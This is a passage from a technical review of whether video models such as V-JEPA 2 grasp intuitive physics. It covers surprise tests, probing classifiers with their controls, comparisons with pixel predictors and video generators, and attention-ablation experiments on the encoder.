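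None of six ways of reading surprise from the model matched the human ratings better than motion did. These included measuring the prediction error with different context lengths, after removing the part that motion explains, only in the region around the magician's hands, and when the trick is revealed. Magic videos were also compared with merely funny ones. The largest set of readings covered all three model sizes, but the belief probe, which compares a prediction with "object present" and "object absent", covered only the middle size.

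The tricks are a limited test of physical expectations. In one collection, only 3 of the 99 moments that people rated as surprising fall within a second of a closed hand reopening, so the belief probe rarely covered what viewers reacted to. Objects typically stay hidden for 1.5 seconds in one collection and 3 seconds in another, according to a language model's labels that no person checked. A weak memory could produce the same result as a lack of expectations. The tricks also have no matched versions in which the coin is still in the hand, so we can't compare the two to control for the difficulty of the scene.

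Nothing impossible happens in a filmed magic trick, either. Viewers are surprised because they miss the secret move. For a model's prediction error to match that surprise, the model would have to track the coin into the hand and miss the same move. The result is therefore good evidence against using V-JEPA 2's error as a stand-in for human surprise, but weaker evidence about what the model has learned about hidden objects.

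### Flipped and reversed videos

*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026), a poster at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, raises another objection to the surprise tests. An object that jumps across the screen breaks the law of continuity, but it also moves in a way that hardly ever occurs in natural video. The unusual motion alone could raise V-JEPA's error.

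They therefore transformed the GRASP and IntPhys videos in ways that keep the low-level statistics of motion. A left-right flip leaves the physics intact. An up-down flip makes objects fall upwards, and playing a video backwards can make a ball bounce higher each time, so both changes make videos implausible when gravity or momentum matters.

On GRASP, V-JEPA's prediction error rose when videos were flipped vertically or played in reverse, but not when they were flipped horizontally. A model that has learned about gravity and inertia should show this pattern. On IntPhys, the error rose only for the horizontal flips. Hu and colleagues conclude that the results challenge earlier claims about the model's physical understanding. The abstract doesn't report how large either effect was.

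Part of the IntPhys result may not indicate a flaw in the model. A ball rolling at a steady speed looks just as natural when the video runs backwards, so that reversal should not raise prediction error. The rise for left-right flips is harder to justify, because a mirrored video is always as plausible as the original.

*Temporal Reversal Asymmetry* (2026) compares the errors of four video models on 380 physics simulations played forwards and backwards. For V-JEPA 2, the gap between forward and backward errors was largest when objects lost energy at a moderate rate, such as when they kept half their speed at each bounce. The gap was close to zero for reversible motion and for motion that died out quickly, which left little to see. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, had larger errors on the forward videos than on the reversed ones.

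V-JEPA 2's error therefore depends on how motion unfolds over time. But an object that is losing energy speeds up when the video is reversed, and this acceleration may be hard to predict whether or not it is possible. In the IntPhys 2 scene that Bordes and colleagues plotted, the error rose when a ball accelerated in an ordinary way.

### What matched videos rule out

Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA's errors on matched videos rather than relying on the error for a single video. In a full IntPhys set, the effects of colour, lighting, clutter and still content largely cancel. Untrained networks score close to chance on IntPhys, so accidental cues that any network would pick up can't explain V-JEPA's success either.

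Matching does not remove unusual motion when an object vanishes or jumps in plain view, so the objection from Hu and colleagues still applies to those videos. The objection is weaker when the change happens behind a screen, because no two successive frames show a jump. V-JEPA also ranked these hidden violations almost perfectly, so something other than unusual motion must explain those results. The explanation need not be object permanence, because in the simplest scenes the model only has to predict that the stage will stay unchanged.

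Xie and Alanwar gave V-JEPA 2's predictor extra training on scenes of randomly jumping objects, which could hardly teach a network that objects persist. Yet with two context frames, this training raised the middle-sized model's IntPhys accuracy by 4.5 points and the largest model's from 54.2% to 70.0%. Xie and Alanwar attribute this part of the gain to the predictor adapting to the look of simple computer graphics. A higher score on IntPhys's matched videos therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned more about objects. But the middle-sized model already scored well above chance before this training, and that must come from what it learned from ordinary video.

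The evidence supports using V-JEPA's error to rank closely matched videos in the kinds of scene where researchers have tested the ranking, but not using it as a general detector of impossible events. For a general detector, impossible videos would need the higher error under every relevant combination of motion and setting, and one threshold would have to keep false alarms and misses acceptably low in new scenes. V-JEPA 2's error meets neither requirement in the platform experiment. Hristov and colleagues could still recover a modest amount of physical information from the model's features with a trained classifier, so the network contains some physical information despite the error's failure.

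Ranking videos by prediction error can also be useful outside the laboratory datasets. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had video generators make 16 versions of the same scene and kept the one that V-JEPA 2 predicted with the least error. They scored the results with PhysicsIQ, which compares each generated video with real footage of what happened next.

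| Generator, starting from one image | Single version | Chosen by V-JEPA 2 | Chosen by VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM | 27.8% | 32.9% | 29.4% |
| MAGI-1 | 29.8% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Wan2.2 | 38.3% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
| Sora 2 | 42.3% | 46.4% | 42.9% |

The 16 versions start from the same image and text, so they share much of the scene's difficulty, as the videos in a matched pair do. Choosing the version with the lowest V-JEPA 2 error raised the score by 4 to 7 points for every generator, while choosing by a pixel predictor's error added less than 2. But when Yuan and colleagues used V-JEPA 2's error to steer a single video during generation, the score rose by only 0.1 points for vLDM and did not rise for MAGI-1. Choosing the most predictable version will also still return an impossible video if all 16 are impossible.

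## Reading physics out of frozen features with trained probes

V-JEPA 2's prediction error was lower for a ball that passed through a solid platform than for one that landed on it. Its encoder may still produce different features for possible and impossible videos. To check, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on the frozen encoder's features for labelled videos, then test it on new videos. They usually don't use the predictor.

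A probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of videos labeled "possible" or "impossible", while a surprise test requires no such training. A high probe score may therefore reflect what the network had already learned or what the probe learned from these labels.

### Three kinds of probe

V-JEPA's encoder produces a list of numbers, hᵢ, for each of the N tubelets in a clip. A linear probe usually works on their average:

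1. Average the tokens: h̄ = (1/N) × Σᵢ hᵢ
2. Multiply each feature by a learned weight and add up the results: s = w·h̄ + b
3. Turn the score into a probability that the video is possible: 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training changes only w and b. The billion-parameter V-JEPA 2 encoder produces 1,408 features per token, so the probe has 1,409 adjustable numbers.

A multilayer probe puts a hidden layer between the average and the score:

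s = w₂·g(W₁h̄ + b₁) + b₂

The function g transforms the result nonlinearly, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to a combination of features, which a weighted sum cannot do. With 1,024 hidden units, the probe has about 1.4 million weights.

An attentive probe learns how much each token should count. It has a learned query q, a list of d numbers, and two learned matrices, K and V:

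- Attention weight of token i: aᵢ = exp(q·Khᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·Khⱼ/√d)
- Weighted sum: z = Σᵢ aᵢVhᵢ
- Score: s = classifier(q + z)

The attention weights add up to 1, and a token gets a large weight if Khᵢ points in the same direction as the query. For V-JEPA, Bardes and colleagues used a two-layer network followed by a linear layer as the classifier. They saw no reason why V-JEPA's training should make categories separable by a weighted sum. Replacing average pooling with attention pooling raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.7% on Kinetics-400 and from 50.1% to 66.2% on Something-Something v2. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier uses of attention pooling, such as picking out salient regions for image retrieval.

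### How averaging can hide a violation

Suppose a ball vanishes in plain view, and one feature takes the value 5 in the four tubelets where this happens and 0 in the other 1,564. The feature's average over all tubelets is 20/1,568, or about 0.013. If that average varies by 0.05 between ordinary videos for unrelated reasons, a linear probe has little chance of detecting the event.

An attentive probe can learn a query that matches those four tokens. If q·Khᵢ/√d is 8 for each of them and 0 for the rest, each gets e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times the weight of any other token. Together the four receive 88% of the attention, and the weighted sum for this feature is about 4.4.

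Averaging does less harm in real encoders than in this example, because each token's features can draw on the whole clip and a violation may leave traces in many tokens. But when a linear probe fails on averaged tokens, a few individual tokens may still contain the information.

### When the probe learns the physics itself

In the IntPhys 2 scene with a brick, a ball either rolls straight on or changes course, and its path is either clear or blocked by the brick. Suppose the averaged features encode only these two facts. A linear probe then adds x to its score if the brick blocks the path and y if the ball rolls straight on.

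| Clip | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brick, ball changes course | Possible | x |
| No brick, ball rolls straight | Possible | y |
| Brick, ball rolls straight | Impossible | x + y |
| No brick, ball changes course | Impossible | 0 |

The scores of the two possible clips add up to x + y, and so do the scores of the two impossible clips, so no choice of x and y scores both possible clips above both impossible ones. A linear probe can do that only if the encoder has already combined the two facts, for example in a feature that is high when the ball and the brick occupy the same place.

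A multilayer probe can combine features itself, so it can learn from labelled examples that a brick together with a straight path means "impossible". It has then learned a rule about solidity from features that encode only the brick and the path.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the features preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, also reports the opposite view, that researchers should use the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information the features contain. That is reasonable for testing whether the encoder has discarded the information, but the raw pixels would pass that test too. For V-JEPA, the more interesting question is whether the encoder has detected that something is wrong.

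### Controls

Researchers use several checks to separate the contribution of the network from that of the probe or the dataset.

| Control | Procedure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes held out whole | Put all versions of a scene in the training set, or all in the test set | Whether the probe merely recognises scenes |
| Random labels | Train the same probe on arbitrary labels | How much the probe can memorise |
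| Untrained network | Train the probe on features from a network with random weights | How much it achieves without anything the network learned |
| Pixel statistics | Train it on colour averages and differences between frames | Whether simple visual cues are enough |
| Shuffled frames | Test it on clips with the frames in random order | Whether order matters |
| Single frame | Test it on one frame repeated throughout | Whether a still picture is enough |

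Hewitt and Liang developed the random-label control for language models. Their real task was to name each word's part of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising each word's tag. A multilayer probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a gap of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a gap of 26.0 points. Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's accuracy is better evidence about the network because that probe was worse at memorising random tags. Cutting the multilayer probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

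This control works because the same words occur in training and testing. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the control to properties of whole sentences, and the same is true of whole videos. If each clip gets its own random label, nothing in the training set helps with a new clip, so even the strongest probe will score at chance. A higher score would suggest a leak, such as near-identical clips with the same label in both the training and test sets. Accuracy on the training clips would show how much the probe can memorise. Even a linear probe with 1,409 parameters can usually fit any labelling of 604 clips, the size of one training set drawn from IntPhys 2.

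Untrained networks matter because, as Belinkov reports, probes recover a good deal even from random features.

### V-JEPA, VideoMAE and LTX-Video compared

In *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained all three kinds of probe on six networks: three generations of V-JEPA, two versions of the pixel predictor VideoMAE, and LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates video by gradually removing noise. They took features at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each network's depth. Their attentive probe also has a self-attention layer, in which the tokens exchange information before the query weighs them, so the probe is itself a small transformer.

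They split the 253 scenes of the main IntPhys 2 set into 151 for training, 51 for validation and 51 for testing, keeping all four clips of each scene in the same split. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips receive higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Four clips can be ranked in 24 ways, and 4 of these put the two possible clips first, so random scoring would give a whole-scene accuracy of one in six, or 16.7%. The table gives whole-scene accuracy, with single-clip accuracy in brackets, for which chance is 50%.

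| IntPhys 2 | Linear | Multilayer | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 51.0% (59.3%) | 45.1% (66.2%) | 56.9% (76.0%) |
| V-JEPA 2 | 41.2% (58.8%) | 56.9% (63.2%) | 58.8% (77.5%) |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 35.3% (58.8%) | 39.2% (57.4%) | 66.7% (76.5%) |
| VideoMAE | 35.3% (58.3%) | 35.3% (59.8%) | 58.8% (74.5%) |
| VideoMAEv2 | 47.1% (56.9%) | 47.1% (56.4%) | 15.7% (50.5%) |
| LTX-Video | 49.0% (61.8%) | 47.1% (61.8%) | 47.1% (68.1%) |

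Nearly all the scores are well above chance, but 51 scenes are too few to rank the networks. With the attentive probe, V-JEPA 2.1 gets 34 scenes right and VideoMAE gets 30, and each score has a standard error of about 7 points. On single clips, VideoMAE scores 74.5% with the attentive probe, within three points of all three V-JEPA models. These figures are not enough to conclude that predicting features teaches a network more about physics than predicting pixels.

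VideoMAEv2 scored 15.7% with the attentive probe, which is what random scores would give, although simpler probes did much better on the same network. The score rose to 31.4% when Punzo and colleagues doubled the probe's maximum training time and made early stopping less strict. A poor result with an attentive probe can therefore mean that the probe did not train properly.

The second benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, consists of pairs of similar videos that share a question but have opposite answers. Punzo and colleagues kept only the questions about whether an event is physically plausible, which left 9,886 videos. A pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both videos correctly, so independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time. Single-clip accuracy is again in brackets.

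| Minimal Video Pairs | Linear | Multilayer | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.7% (71.6%) | 87.3% (93.0%) | 94.0% (96.6%) |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.3% (68.0%) | 86.8% (92.8%) | 93.3% (96.5%) |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.9% (67.2%) | 70.8% (83.1%) | 93.7% (96.5%) |
| VideoMAE | 37.5% (64.0%) | 64.4% (80.1%) | 92.0% (95.1%) |
| VideoMAEv2 | 38.6% (64.9%) | 66.1% (80.4%) | 91.1% (94.9%) |
| LTX-Video | 50.0% (71.3%) | 69.2% (82.8%) | 84.3% (91.8%) |

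These figures are more stable because the test set has nearly a thousand pairs. V-JEPA's 94.0% has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

Scores above 90% may not show near-mastery of intuitive physics, because the probe had about 5,900 labelled clips to learn from, roughly ten times as many as on IntPhys 2. Punzo and colleagues also balanced the split by source and question template, so the test videos are new examples of familiar types, and a powerful probe can learn what an impossible event looks like in each type. With the attentive probe, the three V-JEPA models and the two VideoMAE models score within three points of one another despite very different training, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from what the probe learns. Punzo and colleagues don't report results for untrained networks or pixel statistics, which would have helped to measure the probe's contribution. V-JEPA's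 advantage is clearer with the multilayer probe, where it leads VideoMAE by 23 points.

The best layer depth for probing depended on the benchmark. On Minimal Video Pairs, V-JEPA's multilayer probe rose from 59.5% a quarter of the way through the network to 87.3% at the end. On IntPhys 2, it scored 15.7%, about chance, at a quarter of the way and 45.1% from the halfway point on. V-JEPA 2 reached 56.9% at three quarters and dropped to 47.1% at the end. The tables report each network's best layer, apparently chosen by test score, which inflates every network's result. This inflates LTX-Video's result most, because it is the best of 40 combinations of layer and noise level rather than the best of four layers.

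For V-JEPA, linear probes read more of the signal on IntPhys 2 than on Minimal Video Pairs by one measure but less by another. In whole-scene accuracy, the linear probe's gain over chance is about 85% of the attentive probe's on IntPhys 2 and about 34% on Minimal Video Pairs. This fits Punzo and colleagues' conclusion that linear probes can already read more of the signal on IntPhys 2. In single-clip accuracy, the figures are 36% on IntPhys 2 and 46% on Minimal Video Pairs, which is the opposite order.

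### What shuffled frames reveal

For the temporal controls, Punzo and colleagues kept each trained probe fixed and changed the test videos. They report the relative drop in score. The table shows the attentive probe's remaining scores, calculated from those drops.

| | Original | Frames shuffled | Single frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, IntPhys 2 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 13.7% |
| V-JEPA 2, IntPhys 2 | 58.8% | 41.2% | 19.6% |
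| V-JEPA 2.1, IntPhys 2 | 66.7% | 41.2% | 11.8% |
| V-JEPA, Minimal Video Pairs | 94.0% | 72.1% | 10.6% |
| LTX-Video, Minimal Video Pairs | 84.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% |

With one repeated frame, most scores fall below chance because the two videos in a minimal pair can look nearly the same in a still. The probe then gives both videos the same label, which is wrong for one of them. The same happens in the IntPhys 2 scenes, where a single frame cannot show that the beginning and end are inconsistent.

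Shuffling the frames does less damage. V-JEPA's attentive probe on IntPhys 2 performs just as well on shuffled clips, and Punzo and colleagues take this as a strong sign that it relies on biases in the dataset. A more charitable explanation is that the probe detects the violation itself. In a permanence scene, only the impossible clips mix frames that show one object with frames that show two, and a probe could detect this mixture whatever the order of the frames. But detecting it does not require the network to keep track of an object behind the screen.

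A large drop is ambiguous too. The probe never saw shuffled videos in training, so it may fail because their features are unfamiliar, not because the answer depended on frame order. Training a second probe on shuffled videos would distinguish between these explanations.

### A stricter test with linear probes

Hristov and colleagues used only linear probes, on 57 IntPhys 2 scenes. They divided the scenes into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on three of the others, using the fourth for validation. They also included three altered versions of every clip, with shifted hues, reduced brightness or recoloured objects, and kept all versions of a scene in the same group. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on 100 simple pixel statistics, such as colour histograms and frame differences.

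| Features | Possible or impossible | The same, unaltered clips only | Which of four appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.9% | 54.8% | 97.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 95.3% |
| Pixel statistics | 50.0% | 51.8% | 79.1% |

Only V-JEPA 2 is above chance at recognising impossible events (95% confidence interval 54.2% to 61.8%). Its 3.1-point lead over pixel statistics on the unaltered clips could be due to chance. Hristov and colleagues also found no clear lead over either comparison on the 38 separate scenes they had used for development, and they settled on the final split only after an error in the first one. There is therefore some evidence that V-JEPA 2's features carry linearly readable information about violations, but it is weak.

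V-JEPA 2 needed no long-term memory for this task, because the encoder received 64 frames spread evenly over the whole video, including the moments before and after an object was hidden. V-JEPA 2 also scored only a little above 50% in the surprise tests on IntPhys 2, but there the short window was a plausible explanation.

Punzo and colleagues report 58.8% of scenes for V-JEPA 2 on the same benchmark. This figure means something quite different from the 57.9%, though the two numbers are close. They are easier to compare with the probe and the measure side by side.

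| Source | Probe | Measure | Chance | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hristov and colleagues | Linear | Single clips | 50% | 57.9% | 49.2% |
| Punzo and colleagues | Linear | Single clips | 50% | 58.8% | 56.9% |
| Punzo and colleagues | Linear | Whole scenes | 16.7% | 41.2% | 47.1% |
| Punzo and colleagues | Attentive | Single clips | 50% | 77.5% | 50.5% |
| Punzo and colleagues | Attentive | Whole scenes | 16.7% | 58.8% | 15.7% |

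Using the same kind of probe and the same measure, the two groups report almost identical results for V-JEPA 2 but differ by nearly eight points on VideoMAEv2. Punzo and colleagues had more training scenes and reported the best of four layers, and their 204 test clips give a standard error of at least 3.5 points, so the gap needs no other explanation.

Whole-scene accuracy compares clips that share a setting, as pairwise accuracy does in the surprise tests. A probe can rank the four clips correctly even if the setting pushes all their scores above or below the threshold. This is how the linear probe on V-JEPA 2 gets 41% of scenes entirely right, compared with 17% expected by chance, while classifying only 59% of single clips correctly. The remaining difference comes from the attentive probe, which adds almost 19 points on single clips. Some of that gain must come from information that averaging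 hides, and some may come from physics that the probe learned from the 604 training clips. The published controls don't show how much each contributes.

### Video generators

A network trained only to generate video may also contain information about physical plausibility. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Parsa Esmati and co-workers probed three diffusion models, WAN, CogVideoX and LTX-Video. These models generate video by removing noise step by step, so they have no ready-made features for an existing video. The researchers therefore ran the process backwards, compressing each video with the model's autoencoder and moving from the compressed code towards noise in 100 steps. They recorded the network's internal features along the way and trained a linear probe on the averaged features of each block of layers.

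When WAN's input was halfway to noise, probes on its features averaged 81.3% on single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel-lab, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. The other two generators also beat V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. This conflicts only partly with Punzo and colleagues' results. With their linear probes, a generator, LTX-Video, also had the highest single-clip accuracy on IntPhys 2 and the highest pair consistency on Minimal Video Pairs. V-JEPA overtook it only when the probe could combine features or attend to individual tokens.

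The ten-point gap calls for some caution, partly because the figures average over all the blocks of a network, which lowers the score of a network whose physical information is concentrated in a few blocks. The split between training and test data is a bigger worry. Esmati and co-workers put 60% of the "scenes" in the training set, but they seem to use the word for single videos, since they mention 180 plausible scenes and IntPhys has 180 possible videos with public labels. If so, versions of the same scene may have ended up on both sides of the split.

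A linear probe on the autoencoder's compressed codes scored 50%, and Esmati and co-workers conclude that the diffusion network constructs the physical signal itself. But the codes must contain at least some of the information, because the autoencoder can reconstruct the video from them. The brick example suggests why the probe fails. In a complete matched set, the possible and impossible clips contain the same frames, so features that describe each moment separately have the same average for both, leaving no difference for a linear probe to learn. The diffusion network must at least relate different moments. Without an untrained network for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this comes from training.

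The reversal also has to be done in many small steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, WAN still reconstructed the videos with only a mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) simply added noise to the videos instead, and still found possible and impossible videos partly separable in CogVideoX's middle layers, even at high noise levels. They also trained a classifier on these features to drop unpromising videos partway through generation. This gave results as good as picking the best of four finished videos and took 37% less time.

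The subtitle of Esmati and co-workers' paper states that these models "know more than they show". Their evidence that the models know more comes from probes that read plausibility from videos other people made. For the claim that the models show less, they rely on earlier studies in which video generators failed to extrapolate simple mechanics. They also tested whether the readable information affects what WAN generates, by adding noise to one block at a time. Noise in the first nine blocks reduced the result's plausibility the most, as measured by the probe, but the information was easiest to read much later, at block 22. However, noise in an early block can spoil everything that follows, so this test doesn't show that the physics is located in the early blocks.

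### Permanence, continuity and solidity

Most probe results are not broken down by principle. Punzo and colleagues made sure to include every principle in each part of their IntPhys 2 split, but they report only overall scores, as do Hristov and colleagues. An attentive probe that gets two thirds of the scenes right might succeed on permanence and fail on solidity.

Esmati and co-workers do break down their linear results on IntPhys 2. All seven networks, including two V-JEPA 2 models, score between roughly 55% and 68% on every principle:

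- **Permanence:** no type of network stands out.
- **Continuity:** LTX-Video does best.
- **Solidity:** the generators are marginally ahead of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE.
- **Immutability:** V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE lead.

With about 100 test clips per principle, the standard error is around 5 points, so most of these differences could be noise. The solidity result is still of some interest because surprise tests have given no convincing evidence that V-JEPA models expect solid objects to block each other. V-JEPA 2's features seem to contain at least a weak trace of solidity violations. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of solid objects passing through each other, and VideoMAE's features contain a similar trace. None of these groups trained a probe on permanence and tested it on solidity, which would show whether the features distinguish impossible events in general or only particular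 kinds.

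## Where physical information sits in the encoder and whether the model uses it

If a probe can detect impossible videos from V-JEPA 2's features, the features contain that information, but the rest of the model may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example. A network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes the hidden values i + j, i + j + k and k. Its output is a copy of the second. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first hidden value, but setting that value to zero leaves the output at 9.

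To test whether a network uses some information, researchers change its features and see whether its output changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), they remove whatever the probe reads. If the probe's weights are w and the features are h, they subtract the part of h that lies along w:

new h = h − (w·h / w·w) × w

One test removes the part of the features that lies along w, the direction a linear probe reads, so that the probe gives every input the same score. If the network then does worse at its task, it needed something along w. In activation patching, researchers instead copy features from one input into the network's processing of another and check whether the output shifts toward what the first input would produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the result can depend on which layer and tokens researchers patch.

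Probing and patching can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows this in an image transformer trained to count shapes. In the middle layers, a probe could recover little about the total count from the tokens that cover a shape, yet patching such a token from an image with two shapes into an image with one made the network output "two". In the last layers, probes recovered the count from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect on the output.

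V-JEPA 2's encoder passes features to the predictor rather than giving an answer that researchers could observe. The natural way to test whether the model uses physical information is therefore to change the features and check whether the predictions change. Most experiments on video encoders instead measure the effect of a change with another probe.

### A jump at one third of the depth

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, by Sonia Joseph and co-workers, gives the most detailed map of physical information in V-JEPA 2. They trained a linear probe at every layer to recognise impossible IntPhys videos. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stays near 50% in the early layers, then jumps to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through. It peaks in the middle third and falls towards the output. The same jump appears for permanence, shape constancy and continuity. It also appears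 in the largest VideoMAEv2 model, but not reliably in the smaller ones.

Other benchmarks match this pattern only partly. The multilayer probes in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* also did better on V-JEPA 2's later layers than at a quarter of the depth, but on Minimal Video Pairs they did best at the last layer, so the decline towards the output does not appear on every benchmark.

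Joseph and co-workers ran the same layer-by-layer analysis on other tasks to check whether all information becomes readable at this depth. They found a similar jump for distinguishing normal videos from videos with shuffled frames, but not for counting objects, recognising images or classifying actions. The jump may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to how frames fit together over time. That sensitivity alone would help with IntPhys, where the possible and impossible videos in a set contain the same frames in different combinations.

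### Speed and direction

Joseph and co-workers rendered 392 clips of a single ball rolling across a floor, seen from above, to test which physical quantities probes could read from the encoder. The clips combine eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and each lasts two thirds of a second. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the jump onwards. This is probably because each tubelet covers two frames, and the image changes more between them when the ball is moving faster. The amount of change indicates the ball's speed but not its direction.

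Early layers already contain signals about the ball's direction of motion, but these depend on where the ball is in the frame. At the jump between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer ViT-L model, direction becomes readable from individual tokens, and a probe trained on one half of the frame begins to work on the other half. The jump may be where direction becomes independent of position. The earlier signals may explain why *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports 96% probe accuracy for eight directions of motion from very early layers of the same model.

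Probes were far less accurate in scenes with several objects. Joseph and co-workers trained a separate probe for each type of object in CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects. Readability again rose about one third of the way through the encoder, but R², the share of the variation in motion that a probe accounts for, stayed below about 0.35 for every object type, compared with 0.97 for the direction of the single ball. Averaging all the tokens mixes the motions of different objects, so the probing method may explain part of the drop. We can infer little from the single-ball results about how precisely V-JEPA 2 represents each object's motion in a crowded scene.

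### The case against a built-in physics engine

ADEPT, the 2019 model with built-in objects, tracks each object's position and velocity and runs a physics engine on them. Some cognitive scientists think people do something similar, while others think people rely on rules of thumb for particular situations. Joseph and co-workers argue that V-JEPA 2 is closer to using rules of thumb, because its features lack five properties they would expect of a physics engine.

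| Expected of a physics engine | Reported for V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|
| It derives acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable at the same depth as velocity |
| It stores velocity as horizontal and vertical parts | Speed and direction fit the features better |
| It stores each variable in a few numbers | Direction takes up dozens of dimensions |
| It stores an object's motion with that object | Direction is readable from tokens across the frame |
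| It reuses variables for different judgements | Direction and possible-or-impossible judgements barely overlap |

Several of these findings are weaker than they look. In the 280 clips used to study acceleration, a constant force pushes a ball from rest. The ball's average speed over a clip of length T is therefore aT/2, where a is its acceleration, so a probe can recover acceleration from any feature that tracks speed. The experiment can't show that the encoder computes acceleration without computing velocity.

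It is also unclear whether the encoder should tie motion to an object in these scenes. When one ball moves across an empty floor, its direction is the direction of all the motion in the video, so spreading that information across the frame loses nothing. Speed and direction together contain the same information as horizontal and vertical velocity, and a physics engine could use either pair.

The number of dimensions is a more substantial finding. Joseph and co-workers trained a probe for direction, removed the dimensions it used, trained another on the remainder, and repeated this until the probes failed. Around the jump, direction filled about 40 to 50 dimensions, and the signal distinguishing possible from impossible events filled about 20. Individual units respond most strongly to particular directions, which together cover the whole circle, much as in the visual cortex of primates. But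 a network can spread one angle over many units and still use it as a single variable, so the number of dimensions doesn't show how many computations use the angle.

### What a right angle between probes means

The study's strongest claim is that V-JEPA 2 does not reuse direction when it distinguishes possible from impossible events. This claim depends on the angle between probes.

Suppose a layer has two features. A direction probe has the weights (1, 0) and an impossibility probe has the weights (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is (1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (1 × 1) = 0, so the angle is 90°. Raising the first feature changes the direction score but not the impossibility score. If the impossibility probe had the weights (1, 1) instead, the angle would be 45° and the same change would affect both scores.

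In layer 8 of ViT-L, the direction probes span 136 of the 1,024 dimensions and the impossibility probes span 15. About 12.9% of the impossibility space lies inside the direction space, and the average angle is 69°. Chance would produce about the same overlap, since a random space of 136 dimensions would contain on average 136/1,024, or 13.3%, of any given vector, which also corresponds to an angle of about 69°. For speed, the overlap is 3.0%, against 2.7% by chance. Joseph and co-workers conclude that the encoder neither reuses direction nor relies on another variable common to both tasks.

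A program that reuses velocity to detect impossible events could still produce perpendicular velocity and impossibility probes, so the right angle doesn't show that the model ignores velocity. For example, suppose a ball goes behind a screen at position 0, moving at 2 metres per second, and comes out three seconds later. The program multiplies velocity by time to predict a position of 6 metres, then computes the error e, the distance between the predicted and actual positions. It stores velocity v as its first feature and e as its second. A velocity probe then has the weights (1, 0) and an impossibility probe has (0, 1), which are perpendicular even though the program needed v to compute e. Balls moving left are no more likely to vanish than balls moving right, so a good impossibility probe should give velocity no weight.

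The weights are also uncertain because, with 1,024 features and fewer than 400 videos per task, many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well. The choice among them is partly arbitrary, which pushes the measured overlap towards chance. A better test would remove the direction signal from the features and check whether the later layers can still distinguish possible from impossible videos.

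### Blocking attention to nearby tokens

Joseph and co-workers intervened on the encoder in a different way. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. At the depth of the jump, some heads concentrate on tokens that are close in space and time. They set the attention to nearby tokens to zero at this depth, scaled up the remaining attention to compensate, and measured what probes could still read.

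| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Image recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 1 patch | 0.96 | 71.4% | 33.8% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches or 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking attention within a one-patch radius stops a token from attending to its own position in the frame and the four adjacent ones, at any time in the clip. This small change lowered the IntPhys score by 7 points without lowering image recognition performance, so comparing the same position at different times seems to matter for detecting impossible events.

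The evidence that attention has to be local in time is weaker. Blocking attention to one time step in either direction hardly lowered the IntPhys score. The score fell to chance only when the block reached three steps in either direction, which removes four to seven of the clip's eight time steps for every token. Joseph and co-workers also report these ablations only for the layers around the jump, so it's hard to say how much those layers differ from the others.

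The table gives more direct evidence than the angles on whether the encoder reuses direction. Blocking three time steps left direction readable but reduced the IntPhys probe to chance. Blocking both nearby patches and time steps made direction nearly unreadable, but the IntPhys probe still scored about 62%. Part of the signal for whether an event is possible therefore seems not to depend on the direction signal that a linear probe reads. The encoder might still contain direction in a form that such a probe misses.

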